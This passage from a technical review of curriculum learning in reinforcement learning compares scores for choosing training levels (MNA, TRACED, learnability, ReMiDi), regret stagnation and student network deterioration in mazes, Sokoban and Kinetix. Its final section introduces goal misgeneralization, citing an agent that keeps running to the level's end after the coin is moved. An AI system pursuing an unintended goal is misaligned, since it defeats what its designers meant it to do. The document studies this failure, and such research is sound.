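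*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* tested its rule for choosing parents by choosing them at random instead. The average return fell only from 48.6 to 46.4, but success against one late-game enemy fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against another from 11.2% to 0.1%. The choice of parents apparently matters most for skills that depend on many earlier ones. The test doesn't isolate the effect of learnability, though, because the original rule also required a parent to have a success rate of at least 0.5 and no descendants that the student could solve more than a quarter of the time.

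The same experiments included SFL as a baseline, and it did not beat ordinary training without a curriculum, which reached a return of 41.6. SFL was at a disadvantage because its test attempts counted towards the budget of two billion steps, leaving fewer for learning. It could also choose only between terrain layouts, while the language model could change the rules of the game, the starting equipment and the goal. When the model could choose only the goal, the return was 42.8, so most of the improvement came from its ability to build easier versions of hard tasks.

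## Revised regret estimates tested on locked-door mazes and Sokoban

Learnability avoids the critic's errors by leaving the critic out of the score. Mead and colleagues instead kept the critic and changed the formula. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), is high for levels where the student does worse than its critic predicted. On mazes with a key and a locked door, MNA worked far better than PVL or MaxMC, but on the puzzle game Sokoban, one method did much worse with MNA than with MaxMC.

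### Mazes that sometimes need a key

The key mazes are grid mazes with one key and one locked door added. The student observes a 5-by-5 patch of squares in front of it, the direction it is facing, and whether it has the key. It picks up the key by walking onto it. To open the door, it must face the door while holding the key and choose a separate "use" action. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, which falls from 1 towards 0.1 the longer the student takes.

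The eight hand-designed test mazes all require the key, but the student can solve most random mazes without it, so the curriculum has to find the few training mazes that teach the student to use the key. The student seldom solves these mazes at first, so a score that favours frequently solved levels will rank them low.

### A lower bound on regret

The derivation of MNA assumes that the same moves always have the same result and that the critic is exact. V(s) is then the average return that the student's current policy will collect from state s onwards.

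After any attempt, one possible plan is to repeat its first k moves exactly and then let the student continue from there. This plan earns the rewards from those k moves plus V(sₖ). The best possible policy does at least as well as the best plan of this kind. Subtracting the student's expected return, V(s₀), gives a lower bound on regret (ignoring the discount):

regret ≥ max over k of (rewards in the first k steps + V(sₖ)) − V(s₀)

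Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.9 once the student reaches the door with the key. The student then wanders off and runs out of time. Repeating the route to the door would give an expected return of 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

A learned critic is not exact, and if it overrates a single state on the route, the maximum will include that error. To reduce this risk, Mead and colleagues take the maximum over a window of n steps instead of the whole attempt. They also replace the prediction of the student's performance with what the student achieved in the window, plus the prediction at its end:

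score at step t = (highest estimate within the window) − (rewards in the window + V(sₜ₊ₙ))

MNA averages this quantity over windows of different lengths, with less weight on longer ones, and then over all the steps of the attempt.

In the example, a window covering the whole attempt gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, although the true regret can't exceed 0.7. The average over many attempts is still a valid lower bound if the critic is exact, because the student's outcomes average V(s₀), but the bound can fail with a learned critic.

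### How MNA ranks the simple maze

Replacing the prediction with the outcome also reverses which attempts score highly. Consider again the maze with one undiscounted reward of 1 and a critic that predicts v at every step. The original lower bound is 1 − v after a success and 0 after a failure, exactly like PVL. When the window covers the whole attempt, MNA is 1 − 1 = 0 after a success and v − 0 = v after a failure. For a student with success rate p:

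expected MNA = (1 − p)v

The table shows the scores when the critic predicts 0.8 for every maze.

| Maze | p | True regret | MNA before excluding unsolved levels | Final MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

MNA ranks the three solved mazes correctly, whereas PVL reverses their order with the same critic. MNA can also rank mazes that look alike from the start. In the earlier example, the critic predicts 0.6 for both the easy corridor and the hidden labyrinth, but their MNA scores are 0 and 0.48, in the same order as their true regrets.

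With an accurate critic, MNA would be no closer to regret than PVL. When v = p, both have an expected value of p(1 − p), which is learnability. When the critic predicts similar success rates for hard and easy mazes, the error shifts MNA towards hard mazes and PVL towards easy ones. For example, if the critic's predictions lie halfway between 0.8 and the real success rates, MNA is highest for mazes that the student solves one time in ten.

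MNA can still overestimate regret when outcomes depend on luck, because its derivation assumes that repeating the same moves will give the same result. With an accurate critic, a coin-toss level has an expected MNA of 0.25, though its true regret is 0.

### The cost of excluding unsolved levels

Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved, because impossible mazes would otherwise share the top score in the table. They call such levels "approximately unsolvable", since checking whether a solution exists is often impractical in complex environments.

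This rule also removes solvable mazes that the student has not yet solved, which have the highest regret. MNA therefore misses the same mazes as learnability, and both need a clear definition of success.

The rule also makes it harder for difficult levels to enter the buffer. In the simple maze, one attempt can never produce a positive score, because a success scores 0 and a failure counts only if the student has solved the maze on another attempt. With two attempts, a positive score requires one success and one failure. The chance of this is 50% for a maze the student solves half the time, but 18% for one it solves a tenth of the time. Real critics weaken this effect, because a successful attempt can also have a positive score if their predictions fall while the student explores a dead end.

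### Results on plain mazes and key mazes

Mead and colleagues trained students on 13-by-13 mazes with each combination of method and score. The table gives the average success rate over eight runs on eight hand-designed mazes of each type. All standard errors are 0.05 or less.

| Method | Score | Plain mazes | Key mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SFL | learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 |
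| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The differences on plain mazes were fairly small. MNA gave the best result in both PLR and ACCEL, but SFL was close behind. On key mazes, changing only the score in PLR raised the success rate from 0.03 to 0.84.

PLR with PVL was much worse than no curriculum. Its students failed every trial in six of the eight key mazes, while students trained on random mazes solved about half of their trials overall. A likely reason is that PVL favoured mazes that the student could already solve without the key, so the student practised with the key less than it would have on random mazes. PLR could do this without an extreme preference for the top-ranked level, because at the temperature used here the top 100 levels in a full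 buffer of 8,000 receive about 54% of the score-based draws.

ACCEL also used PVL as its score and reached 0.45, so PVL alone does not determine the result. ACCEL's edits may have produced useful key mazes that random sampling rarely generated. The paper doesn't report how many of the replayed mazes required the key, which would have tested both explanations.

Mead and colleagues say SFL performed poorly on key mazes and suggest that looking only at the final outcome of an attempt may not be enough there. However, SFL clearly beat domain randomisation and came close to ACCEL with MaxMC. SFL also chooses levels differently from PLR, so without a test of learnability in PLR or MNA in SFL, the gap between 0.68 and 0.84 can't be attributed to the score alone.

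These results are strong evidence that MNA chooses training mazes well, but they don't directly show that it measures regret better. Mead and colleagues inferred that it does from the students' test performance. They did not compare any score with true regret, which a route-finding program that tracks the key could have calculated.

### A generator that builds the maze during the attempt

Replay methods depend on random sampling or editing to produce useful mazes. Mead and colleagues also proposed a trained generator, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), which builds each maze while the student explores it:

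1. The maze starts with no contents, and the student starts at a random position.
2. The generator fills in every undecided square that the student can see. It picks one square at a time and makes it empty, a wall, the goal, the key or the door.
3. The student takes one action, which may bring new squares into view.
4. The generator fills those in before the student can act again.

The generator can't change a square once it has filled it, and it can place only one goal, one key and one door. Its view matches the student's, with an added marker for undecided squares, and it has a memory of earlier observations. A penalty keeps its choices close to a fixed distribution in which the goal, key and door each have a 1% chance and the rest is split evenly between walls and empty squares.

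Building the maze gradually gives the generator more useful feedback than a single score for the finished maze. PVL, MaxMC and MNA are all averages over the student's steps, so DEGen can split the score and reward the generator for the steps that follow each choice. The generator also makes no choices about squares the student never sees, which could not have affected the score.

The rule about unsolved levels is especially important for DEGen because, without it, the generator could get a high MNA by never placing a goal, at least until the critic learned to stop predicting a reward.

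When DEGen was rewarded with MNA, its students solved 96% of trials on plain mazes and 93% on key mazes. Students of a generator that also used MNA but laid out the whole maze in advance solved only 34% and 8%, so the way the generator built the maze made a large difference.

### Exploitation or a poor objective?

When Mead and colleagues rewarded DEGen with PVL or MaxMC, it produced students no better than domain randomisation did, and generally worse, on both plain and key mazes. DEGen may have exploited the scores by learning to build unusual mazes that score far too high. But the scores may also rank ordinary mazes badly, in which case any method that uses them to choose mazes will choose badly.

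There is good evidence that the scores were poor objectives for key mazes to begin with. PLR with PVL reached only 0.03 there, even though PLR has no trained generator that could exploit errors in the score. If the critic predicts the same value everywhere, the maze that maximises PVL is one the student always solves, so even perfect optimisation would produce the wrong mazes.

The plain-maze results fit exploitation somewhat better. ACCEL reached 0.87 with PVL and 0.86 with MaxMC, so both scores could support a good curriculum, but training a generator to maximise them removed the benefit. However, this comparison changes the whole method of making levels. MaxMC is also at a disadvantage in DEGen because each maze starts blank, so the highest return comes from the few attempts in one round of training, whereas a replay method can record it over many visits. With one attempt and an accurate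 critic, MaxMC averages zero for every success rate and gives the generator almost nothing to learn from.

For this experiment, Mead and colleagues report only the students' success rates on test mazes. These results show that PVL and MaxMC were bad rewards for this generator, but not which kind of failure made them bad. To show that the generator was exploiting errors in the scores, the researchers would need to track the generated mazes' scores and true regret during training and find that the scores rose while true regret stayed flat or fell.

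### Larger mazes and computing time

A DEGen run took about 26 hours on one graphics card. PLR took about 7 hours, ACCEL just under 6, SFL about 11, and domain randomisation 11 to 12. On 13-by-13 key mazes, DEGen reached 0.93, but ACCEL with MNA reached 0.90 in less than a quarter of the time, so there is little reason to use DEGen there.

Its advantage appeared in larger mazes. The researchers trained students on bigger key mazes and tested them on the original test set.

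| Training mazes | PLR with MNA | ACCEL with MNA | DEGen with MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 17 by 17 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 21 by 21 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Mead and colleagues argue that random sampling is less likely to produce a maze that requires the key as the grid grows. A better score can't help if the candidates include almost no useful levels. DEGen can learn to place the key, door and walls so that the student needs the key.

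The comparison matches the number of student updates, not computing time. PLR and ACCEL could have completed about four times as many updates in the time DEGen needed. The two larger sizes also had half as many updates as the smallest, and the experiment doesn't show whether extra training would have closed the gap on 21-by-21 mazes.

DEGen also requires a simple link between parts of the level and what the student sees. In a grid, each observed square corresponds to one choice by the generator, but a change to a 3D game or a robot's surroundings could affect the student's view in many ways. Mead and colleagues suggest replacing the explicit link with a world model, a network that learns to generate the student's observations directly, but they did not test this.

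### Sokoban reverses the ranking

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked storage squares. A single box or storage square that is out of reach can make a puzzle unsolvable. Mead and colleagues trained students on 9-by-9 puzzles, with a "reset" action that returned everything to its starting position. For PLR, SFL and domain randomisation, a random generator placed 15 walls and between one and ten boxes. They then tested the students on 20 hand-made puzzles.

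| Method | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| DEGen | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |

SFL reached 0.02 and domain randomisation 0.00. No method solved four of the 20 puzzles even once.

The paper's explanation is that most of the random puzzles are impossible and many of the solvable ones are probably difficult. Once a score ranks the impossible puzzles low, most of the remaining puzzles may already be hard, so the student needs a curriculum that finds the easier ones. MaxMC's bias towards easier levels could then help. With the constant critic, for example, MaxMC gives the same score to every puzzle the student has solved at least once, while MNA favours those it solves least often.

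ACCEL may benefit most from this bias because one of its edits adds or removes a box and a storage square, so it can start from a puzzle the student handles well and make it slightly harder. If MNA instead selects puzzles near the limit of the student's ability, adding a box may often produce a puzzle the student never solves, which scores zero.

Mead and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the results only partly support it. They state that MaxMC outperformed MNA in the replay methods, but the two scores tied in PLR, where the same excess of hard puzzles should also have favoured MaxMC. DEGen nearly matched the best result using MNA, so MNA can produce a good Sokoban curriculum if the generator supplies suitable puzzles.

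The paper does not explain why SFL almost completely failed. SFL may have found too few random puzzles with a positive learnability score. If fewer than 1,000 of the 25,000 levels it tested had one, levels that scored zero would have filled the rest of its buffer. In addition, half of SFL's training levels were new random puzzles, and training on such puzzles taught the students in the domain-randomisation runs almost nothing.

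Gilewicz and colleagues tested 14 curricula on four-legged robots, and the best method also varied between tasks. None was in the leading group for every robot and set of levels. They also found that training on easy levels can produce large gains without any score. On the Go1 robot, training only on easy random terrain raised success on the random test levels from 35% to 62%, compared with 54% for ACCEL. But on held-out terrain, ACCEL had the higher success rate, 45% compared with 39%.

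Some of ACCEL's lead over other methods can therefore come from starting with easy levels. That would not explain the difference between MaxMC and MNA in Sokoban, because only the score changed there.

### TRACED: adding terms to positive value loss

Cho and colleagues, who argued that PVL captures only part of regret, kept it and added new terms. Their method, TRACED, trains an extra network to predict the student's next observation from its past observations and actions. It then adds the network's average error over an attempt to PVL:

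estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error)

The number α sets the weight of the new term. A maze with an unfamiliar layout tends to have a high prediction error, even if the critic happens to predict the return correctly.

TRACED also adds a term for *co-learnability*, which is meant to measure whether practice on one level helps with others. After the student trains on a level, TRACED calculates the average drop in estimated regret across the levels replayed in the next round. If the estimated regret of two replayed levels falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.3 to 0.2, the earlier level gets a co-learnability of 0.1. TRACED multiplies this by a second weight, β, adds it to the estimated regret, and ranks levels by the total. The rest of the method follows ACCEL.

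The co-learnability measure is crude. It gives every level in the same training round the same credit. It also measures the drop from each replayed level's last recorded score, which may be many rounds old, so the drop can include progress from a lot of other training. Cho and colleagues acknowledge using a simple approximation because calculating each level's real contribution would take too much computation.

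### Results and conflicting ablations

After 10,000 updates, TRACED reached an average success rate of 0.66 on 12 test mazes, compared with 0.54 for ACCEL, 0.45 for PLR and 0.23 for domain randomisation. After 20,000 updates, PLR had reached 0.65 and ACCEL 0.60. TRACED therefore needed about half as many updates as PLR to reach a similar success rate, and each update took only slightly more computing time than ACCEL's. It is unclear whether TRACED would have kept its lead, because Cho and colleagues did not report its average at 20,000 updates. They left it out because longer single runs of both TRACED and ACCEL had shown large swings in performance.

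In a two-legged walking task with a maximum return of 300, TRACED reached an average return of 90 over six test terrains after 10,000 updates, compared with 50 for ACCEL. ACCEL reached 63 after 20,000 updates.

The researchers removed each term to find out which one was responsible. The paper gives two sets of maze results for what should be the same comparisons.

| Version | First set | Second set |
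|---|---|---|
| Both new terms | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prediction error only | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Co-learnability only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Neither (ACCEL) | 0.49 | not given |

In the first set, prediction error accounts for most of the gain, and co-learnability alone makes results worse. In the second set, co-learnability does better than prediction error. The two sets would agree within the margin of error if the paper had swapped two labels, but it doesn't mention the discrepancy. In the walking results, prediction error alone does better, with an average return of 78 against 62 for co-learnability alone, though the uncertainty is large.

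When Cho and colleagues raised α, the weight on prediction error, from 1 to 100, the success rate on mazes fell to 0.07. Prediction error seems useful as a small correction, but it is a poor guide to difficulty by itself. They also warn that it becomes noisy when outcomes are highly random. A level with an unpredictable appearance could keep a high score long after the student had mastered it.

### Does TRACED estimate regret better?

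Cho and colleagues showed that TRACED's mazes gained walls and longer solution routes faster than ACCEL's, but they did not compare their score with true regret. The added complexity doesn't establish high regret, because a complicated maze has little regret if the student has already mastered it.

The researchers offer a theoretical argument instead. Under assumptions about the value function and the prediction loss, they show that one source of error in PVL is at most a constant times the average prediction error. They then claim that setting α equal to this constant removes that source of error from the worst-case bound. This does not follow, because an error of at most 0.3 could be 0, and adding 0.3 would then make the estimate worse. In the experiments, they also chose α by trying several values rather than by calculating the constant.

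The evidence for TRACED, as for MNA, is therefore that it trains better students. We can't tell from the published results which of the two scores is better, because the maze experiments used different test mazes and trained for about 93 million steps with TRACED but up to about 4 billion with MNA.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by making a trial training update on it and measuring how much the student's network weights change, instead of estimating regret. On 12 hand-designed mazes, its average over the middle half of the results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for PLR, the best of the other methods tested. Those methods did not include MNA, TRACED or SFL. The paper's derivation treats a larger update as a larger improvement, which holds if the update follows the true direction of improvement. But an update based on a few lucky or unlucky attempts can also be large,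 so a level decided by chance could still score highly.

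## Levels that stay highly ranked after learning on them has stopped

MNA and TRACED aim for more accurate estimates of regret. But a level can keep a high score long after the student has stopped improving on it. The student may not be able to see enough of the level to do better, in which case even exact regret would mislead the curriculum. Or the student may have become worse at learning, so that it makes little progress even on levels it could otherwise learn from.

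### Regret that no student can remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but the student can't see it and so can't tell the mazes apart. The student makes one move and gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one.

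Suppose the student goes left with probability q:

regret with the goal on the left = 1 − (q − (1 − q)) = 2(1 − q)

regret with the goal on the right = 1 − ((1 − q) − q) = 2q

The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. The student does best by guessing with equal odds, which gives a regret of 1 on both mazes. This regret never goes away, because true regret compares the student with the best policy for each maze, and that policy always picks the correct side.

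Suppose the levels also include ordinary mazes where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing. A student that has never solved any of these mazes has a regret of at most 0.9 on each. A curriculum that maximises exact regret will therefore settle on choosing each T-maze half the time and neglect the mazes where the student could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

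The minimax-regret guarantee still holds, but it ensures only that the worst regret is as low as possible, in this case 1. A student that guesses in the T-mazes meets this standard whether it solves every ordinary maze or none of them. The stronger theorem about solving every solvable level doesn't apply, because no single policy solves both T-mazes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* separates the part of average regret that a student can remove from the part that it can't:

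average regret = (best average return of any single policy − student's average return) + (average of each level's best return − best average return of any single policy)

The second bracket is the *irreducible regret*. With the two T-mazes equally common, the first bracket is 0 − 0 = 0, so the student has nothing left to learn, and the second is 1 − 0 = 1. If every T-maze had its goal on the left, the irreducible regret would be 0, because one policy could solve them all.

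Whether regret is irreducible can also depend on what counts as a level. Suppose the student in the earlier coin-toss example must guess how the coin lands. If each attempt uses a new random toss, the true regret is 0. But if the simulator's random seed is part of the level, the coin lands the same way every time, so the best policy for that level always wins, and a student that can't see the seed has a regret of 0.5.

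### How the practical scores rank a T-maze

The table compares a T-maze with two ordinary mazes. It assumes an accurate critic, no discount, λ = 1, and an outcome that stays uncertain until the last move.

| Level | True regret | Learnability | Expected PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, student guesses | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary maze, half-solved | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary maze, solvable but never solved | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

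The T-maze ranks first or joint first on every score. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, but that limit does not exclude the T-maze.

SFL can stop choosing the two T-mazes if the student happens to settle on always going left. The student's success rate is then 1 in one maze and 0 in the other, so both have a learnability of 0. Training doesn't discourage this policy, because it earns the same average return as guessing when the two mazes are equally common. Under exact regret, the maze with its goal on the right would then have a regret of 2, and the curriculum would choose it until the student went back to guessing.

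### A refined objective

Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax-regret game but add further rounds to it:

1. The student and the curriculum play the usual game until they reach equilibrium.
2. The student's behaviour becomes fixed in every situation it can meet on the levels chosen so far. A situation includes everything the student has observed and done during the attempt.
3. The two play again on the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only in other situations.
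4. The rounds continue until the curriculum has chosen every level at least once.

In the example, the first round settles the student's policy in the T-mazes, which is to guess. The second round can then train the student on ordinary mazes, which the student can tell apart from T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues call the resulting policy *Bayesian level-perfect*. They prove that it is still a minimax-regret policy, that later rounds do not change regret on levels from earlier rounds, and that no new round increases the worst regret on the levels not yet chosen. In every situation the student can reach, it acts optimally for some consistent set of beliefs about which level it is in.

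The policy may still not achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret on the later levels, because some of them may begin with the same observations as earlier levels. The student must keep its fixed behaviour for those observations, even if another behaviour would work better. The proofs also assume a finite set of levels and an equilibrium in every round.

Minimising worst-case regret separately in each situation can make the student ignore evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a student bets $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the clue, it wins $98 on average in either level, so its regret is $2. If it minimises worst-case regret only after seeing the clue, it must guard equally against both levels, however unlikely one of them now is. It then bets at random, and its regret rises to $100.

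### Tests with exact regret

The practical version of the method, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), runs Robust PLR with a series of buffers. After a fixed number of replays, it starts a new buffer and rejects any level where the student's whole attempt would look the same as on a level in an earlier buffer. A single network plays every level and learns only from the parts of an attempt that it can distinguish from those earlier levels. This preserves its earlier behaviour only approximately, since the network could still forget.

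Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR, using exact regret as the score for both wherever they could compute it. Estimation error therefore can't explain Robust PLR's failures in the tests that used exact regret.

The first test of ReMiDi used a one-step game with six levels and two actions. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training reached zero regret on all six. In a second version, the levels shared observations in pairs, and the two levels in each pair had opposite best actions. Ordinary training quickly settled on the pair with the largest rewards, where regret can't fall below 1, and stopped improving on the other two pairs. The rewards in the paper imply that regret on those pairs could have fallen to 0.175. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

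In the maze test, half of all randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi chose T-mazes at first, then moved on to other levels and did better. In another version, half of the levels hid everything the student would normally see. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on these levels, but its students still solved many test mazes. Training on levels with irreducible regret can therefore still teach something useful, though inefficiently.

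The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the student can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 otherwise. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing at random gives a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling the wrong lever when the correct one is visible gives a regret of only 2. Robust PLR almost never trained on the levels with a visible answer and failed them, whereas ReMiDi solved them perfectly. On the guessing levels, both methods were right about one time in 64, which is the best possible.

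Larger rewards make this failure worse, but it can happen without them. If both kinds of level gave a reward of 1 or −1, a student that guessed would still have a regret of about 1.97. A curriculum that maximised regret would stop choosing the visible levels once the student solved more than one in 64 of them.

The last test used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the simulator altered the effect of its actions. On others it had to guess the sign of one action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average return over ten runs for walking without disturbance.

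| Robot | Robust PLR | Worst-case training | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The regret values were approximate because the researchers estimated the best return on the walking levels from a policy trained without disturbances. But the rewards on the guessing levels were so large that a small error in that estimate could hardly have changed the ranking.

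### Why ordinary benchmarks show little of this

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce irreducible regret. They acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, and suggest that this is because a single policy can often do well on every level and because current regret estimates are imperfect.

One policy is often good enough under the usual maze reward, which is 1 − T/250 for success after T steps. A student that checks a 10-step dead end before finding the goal loses 20 steps, or 0.08 of reward. It can't avoid this loss on every maze, but it loses 0.9 if it never solves a maze with a 25-step route, so a curriculum would choose the unsolved maze first. Hidden information matters more when a wrong guess ends the attempt or greatly reduces the reward.

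ReMiDi is also hard to use outside such tests, because it requires knowing which sequences of observations could have come from earlier levels. The researchers could calculate this because their environments were deterministic. In a random environment, a system would have to learn a model of which observations are likely.

Minimax regret can cause another problem when levels look alike. If 80% of real T-mazes have the goal on the left, always going left would give an average return of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but a curriculum that presents both kinds equally often gives the student no reason to prefer the left. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) corrects this by training on simulated experience that matches the real frequencies. Beukman and colleagues note that this correction assumes the curriculum covers all the real levels, and regret stagnation can break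 that assumption.

### When the student stops learning

Hidden information is an unlikely explanation for stalled learning in Kinetix. In this physics simulator, the student controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. It earns 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) gave the student the position, speed and physical properties of every object, so, as they point out, a single policy could in theory be optimal on every level.

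Even so, the choice of curriculum mattered in the tests. SFL did better than domain randomisation, but PLR and ACCEL, both using MaxMC, did not. These results might suggest that PLR and ACCEL were choosing the wrong levels.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked at the student instead, training students with PLR for two billion steps, with five runs at each of three task sizes. Small tasks allow up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, and large ones up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. In these runs, PVL stayed high on large tasks despite low learnability.

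The critic's ranking of outcomes got worse, and so did other properties of the network. Its weights grew at every task size, most on large tasks, and its internal representations of different situations became more alike, also most on large tasks.

These changes accompanied poor performance, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues stress that they may be symptoms rather than causes. The study also does not show that the curriculum damaged the network. PLR had a higher return than domain randomisation, but its critic ranked outcomes less well.

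### What high PVL does and doesn't show

The mismatch between PVL and learnability doesn't prove that PLR passed over more learnable levels, because the figures are averages for each task size.

Such levels probably existed. During their SFL runs, Matthews and colleagues repeatedly tested 12,288 random levels at each of three sizes. Average learnability was low, but the top 1,024 levels had high learnability throughout training at every size. Luck would have inflated those top scores somewhat.

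It is also unclear which score PLR used. Obando-Ceron and colleagues name PVL in the main text of their paper but list MaxMC in the appendix settings. If the appendix is right, PVL still describes the levels that PLR replayed, but PLR chose them by MaxMC.

PVL can also be high on an unsolved Kinetix level even when the critic is accurate, because an attempt can end in success, in touching red, or in a timeout. Suppose the student never succeeds, but touches red in half of its attempts and runs out of time in the other half. Ignoring the small extra reward, its average return is −0.5. Each timeout is 0.5 better than the critic predicted, so expected PVL is 0.25, while learnability is 0 because it counts only successes. If it is possible to always avoid the red shape, the student's true regret is at least 0.5, and it has something worth learning that learnability does not measure.

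### Changing the student but not the replay rule

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether the deterioration mattered by changing how the network learned while keeping the replay rule the same. They tried several known remedies and chose two.

*Weight clipping* limits the critic's weights to a fixed range after every update. With *HL-Gauss*, the critic divides the possible values into 51 ranges and assigns a probability to each. It learns to match a narrow bell curve around the observed target, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the ranges. The correction signal for each range can't exceed 1, however large the error. An ordinary critic instead outputs one number and learns from its squared error, so the correction signal at the output grows in proportion to the error.

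Students trained with both weight clipping and HL-Gauss had higher solve rates and returns at all three task sizes. On large tasks, most of the improvement seems to have come from weight clipping, which performed about as well alone as with HL-Gauss. The widest range tested made performance much worse.

The critic's rankings improved and PVL fell at every size, but learnability did not rise consistently. The replayed levels had about as many shapes and joints as before, so PLR had not switched to simpler levels.

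A level's PVL can therefore change even if the level doesn't. In the maze with a single reward of 1, expected PVL is p(1 − v), where p is the student's success rate and v is the critic's prediction. For a student that succeeds 30% of the time, it is 0.21 with an accurate critic, 0.3 if the critic predicts 0, and 0.03 if the critic predicts 0.9. If the critic deteriorates during training, PLR's buffer will also mix scores from better and worse versions of the critic, so two equally useful levels may rank differently because PLR scored them at different times.

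The same changes improved students trained with SFL, ACCEL and domain randomisation. More accurate critic-based scores can't explain the gains with SFL, which doesn't use the critic to rank levels, or with domain randomisation, which doesn't rank them at all. Some of the poor performance that researchers have blamed on curricula may have come from the student.

It is hard to tell how much stabilising the student helps by itself, because a better student also changes which levels PLR chooses. Researchers could separate the two effects by recording the levels PLR chose for an ordinary student and training a stabilised student on the same sequence, so that any improvement would come from the student alone.

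Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have found a single cause or the best remedy. They tested only Kinetix and one training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the results may depend on PPO's settings. They note that the mismatch they found resembles regret stagnation, but they did not show that any of the regret was irreducible.

Extending PLR runs on small tasks from two billion steps to five billion made the problem easier to see. The ordinary student's return fell, while the stabilised student's kept rising. A comparison of curricula that stops at two billion steps could miss this difference.

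### More than a million parallel simulations

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* gives another reason a student can stall. PPO collects a batch of experience, makes many small updates to the network, then collects a new batch with the updated policy. If the policy changes too much in response to a small, noisy batch, it can keep moving back and forth around a good solution without getting closer.

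The first test of this explanation used a network trained to control 512 simulated robot bodies without an adaptive curriculum. After performance had levelled off, tightening the limit on how far the policy could move from its earlier versions made learning resume at once. The network eventually did as well as one trained under the tighter limit from the start, so it had not lost the ability to learn.

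They then trained students in Kinetix with SFL, using three runs per setting. With the standard 2,048 parallel simulations, performance levelled off before ten billion steps and later declined. With 1,048,576 simulations, spread over 128 graphics processors, performance kept improving up to one trillion steps. The benefit was largest on large tasks, but about 65,000 simulations seemed to be enough on small ones.

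Each simulation contributed 256 steps to a batch, so running more simulations increased the batch size from about 524,000 steps to 268 million. The larger run took about 3,700 batches to reach a trillion steps, while the standard setting took about 19,000 for ten billion. The larger run therefore changed its policy far fewer times, but based each change on much more experience.

In the larger run, SFL also had more levels to choose from, because it tested about 4 million candidates at a time instead of 12,288. To check whether this explained the improvement, the researchers kept 8,192 simulations but increased the number of candidates, with and without a larger buffer. Neither change prevented the plateau. More parallel simulations also expose the student to more distinct levels in each batch, which the researchers mention as an additional explanation.

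Obando-Ceron and colleagues found little benefit from doubling 2,048 simulations to 4,096, but they used PLR on small tasks for only two billion steps. The two results are compatible because larger batches help most in long runs. In their experiments, the stabilised student also did better with only 128 simulations, so weight clipping and HL-Gauss may be useful to researchers who can't run a million simulations. The noisy-batch explanation also has limits, since the paper tested it only on tasks that reward partial progress.

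A curriculum can keep choosing levels on which the student has stopped improving, even if every score is accurate. If the student's success rate on a level stays near 50%, the level's learnability stays near its maximum and SFL keeps choosing it. The size of a training update, which Yuan and colleagues use as their score, is not reliable evidence of progress either. In the robot experiments, students that had stopped improving still had large gradients and made large changes to their policies.

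## Cheese mazes: regret estimates and agents that learn the wrong goal

A curriculum that neglects useful levels can leave a student unskilled, or skilled but pursuing the wrong goal. The second failure is known as *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit experimental demonstrations of it. In one, an agent learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end.

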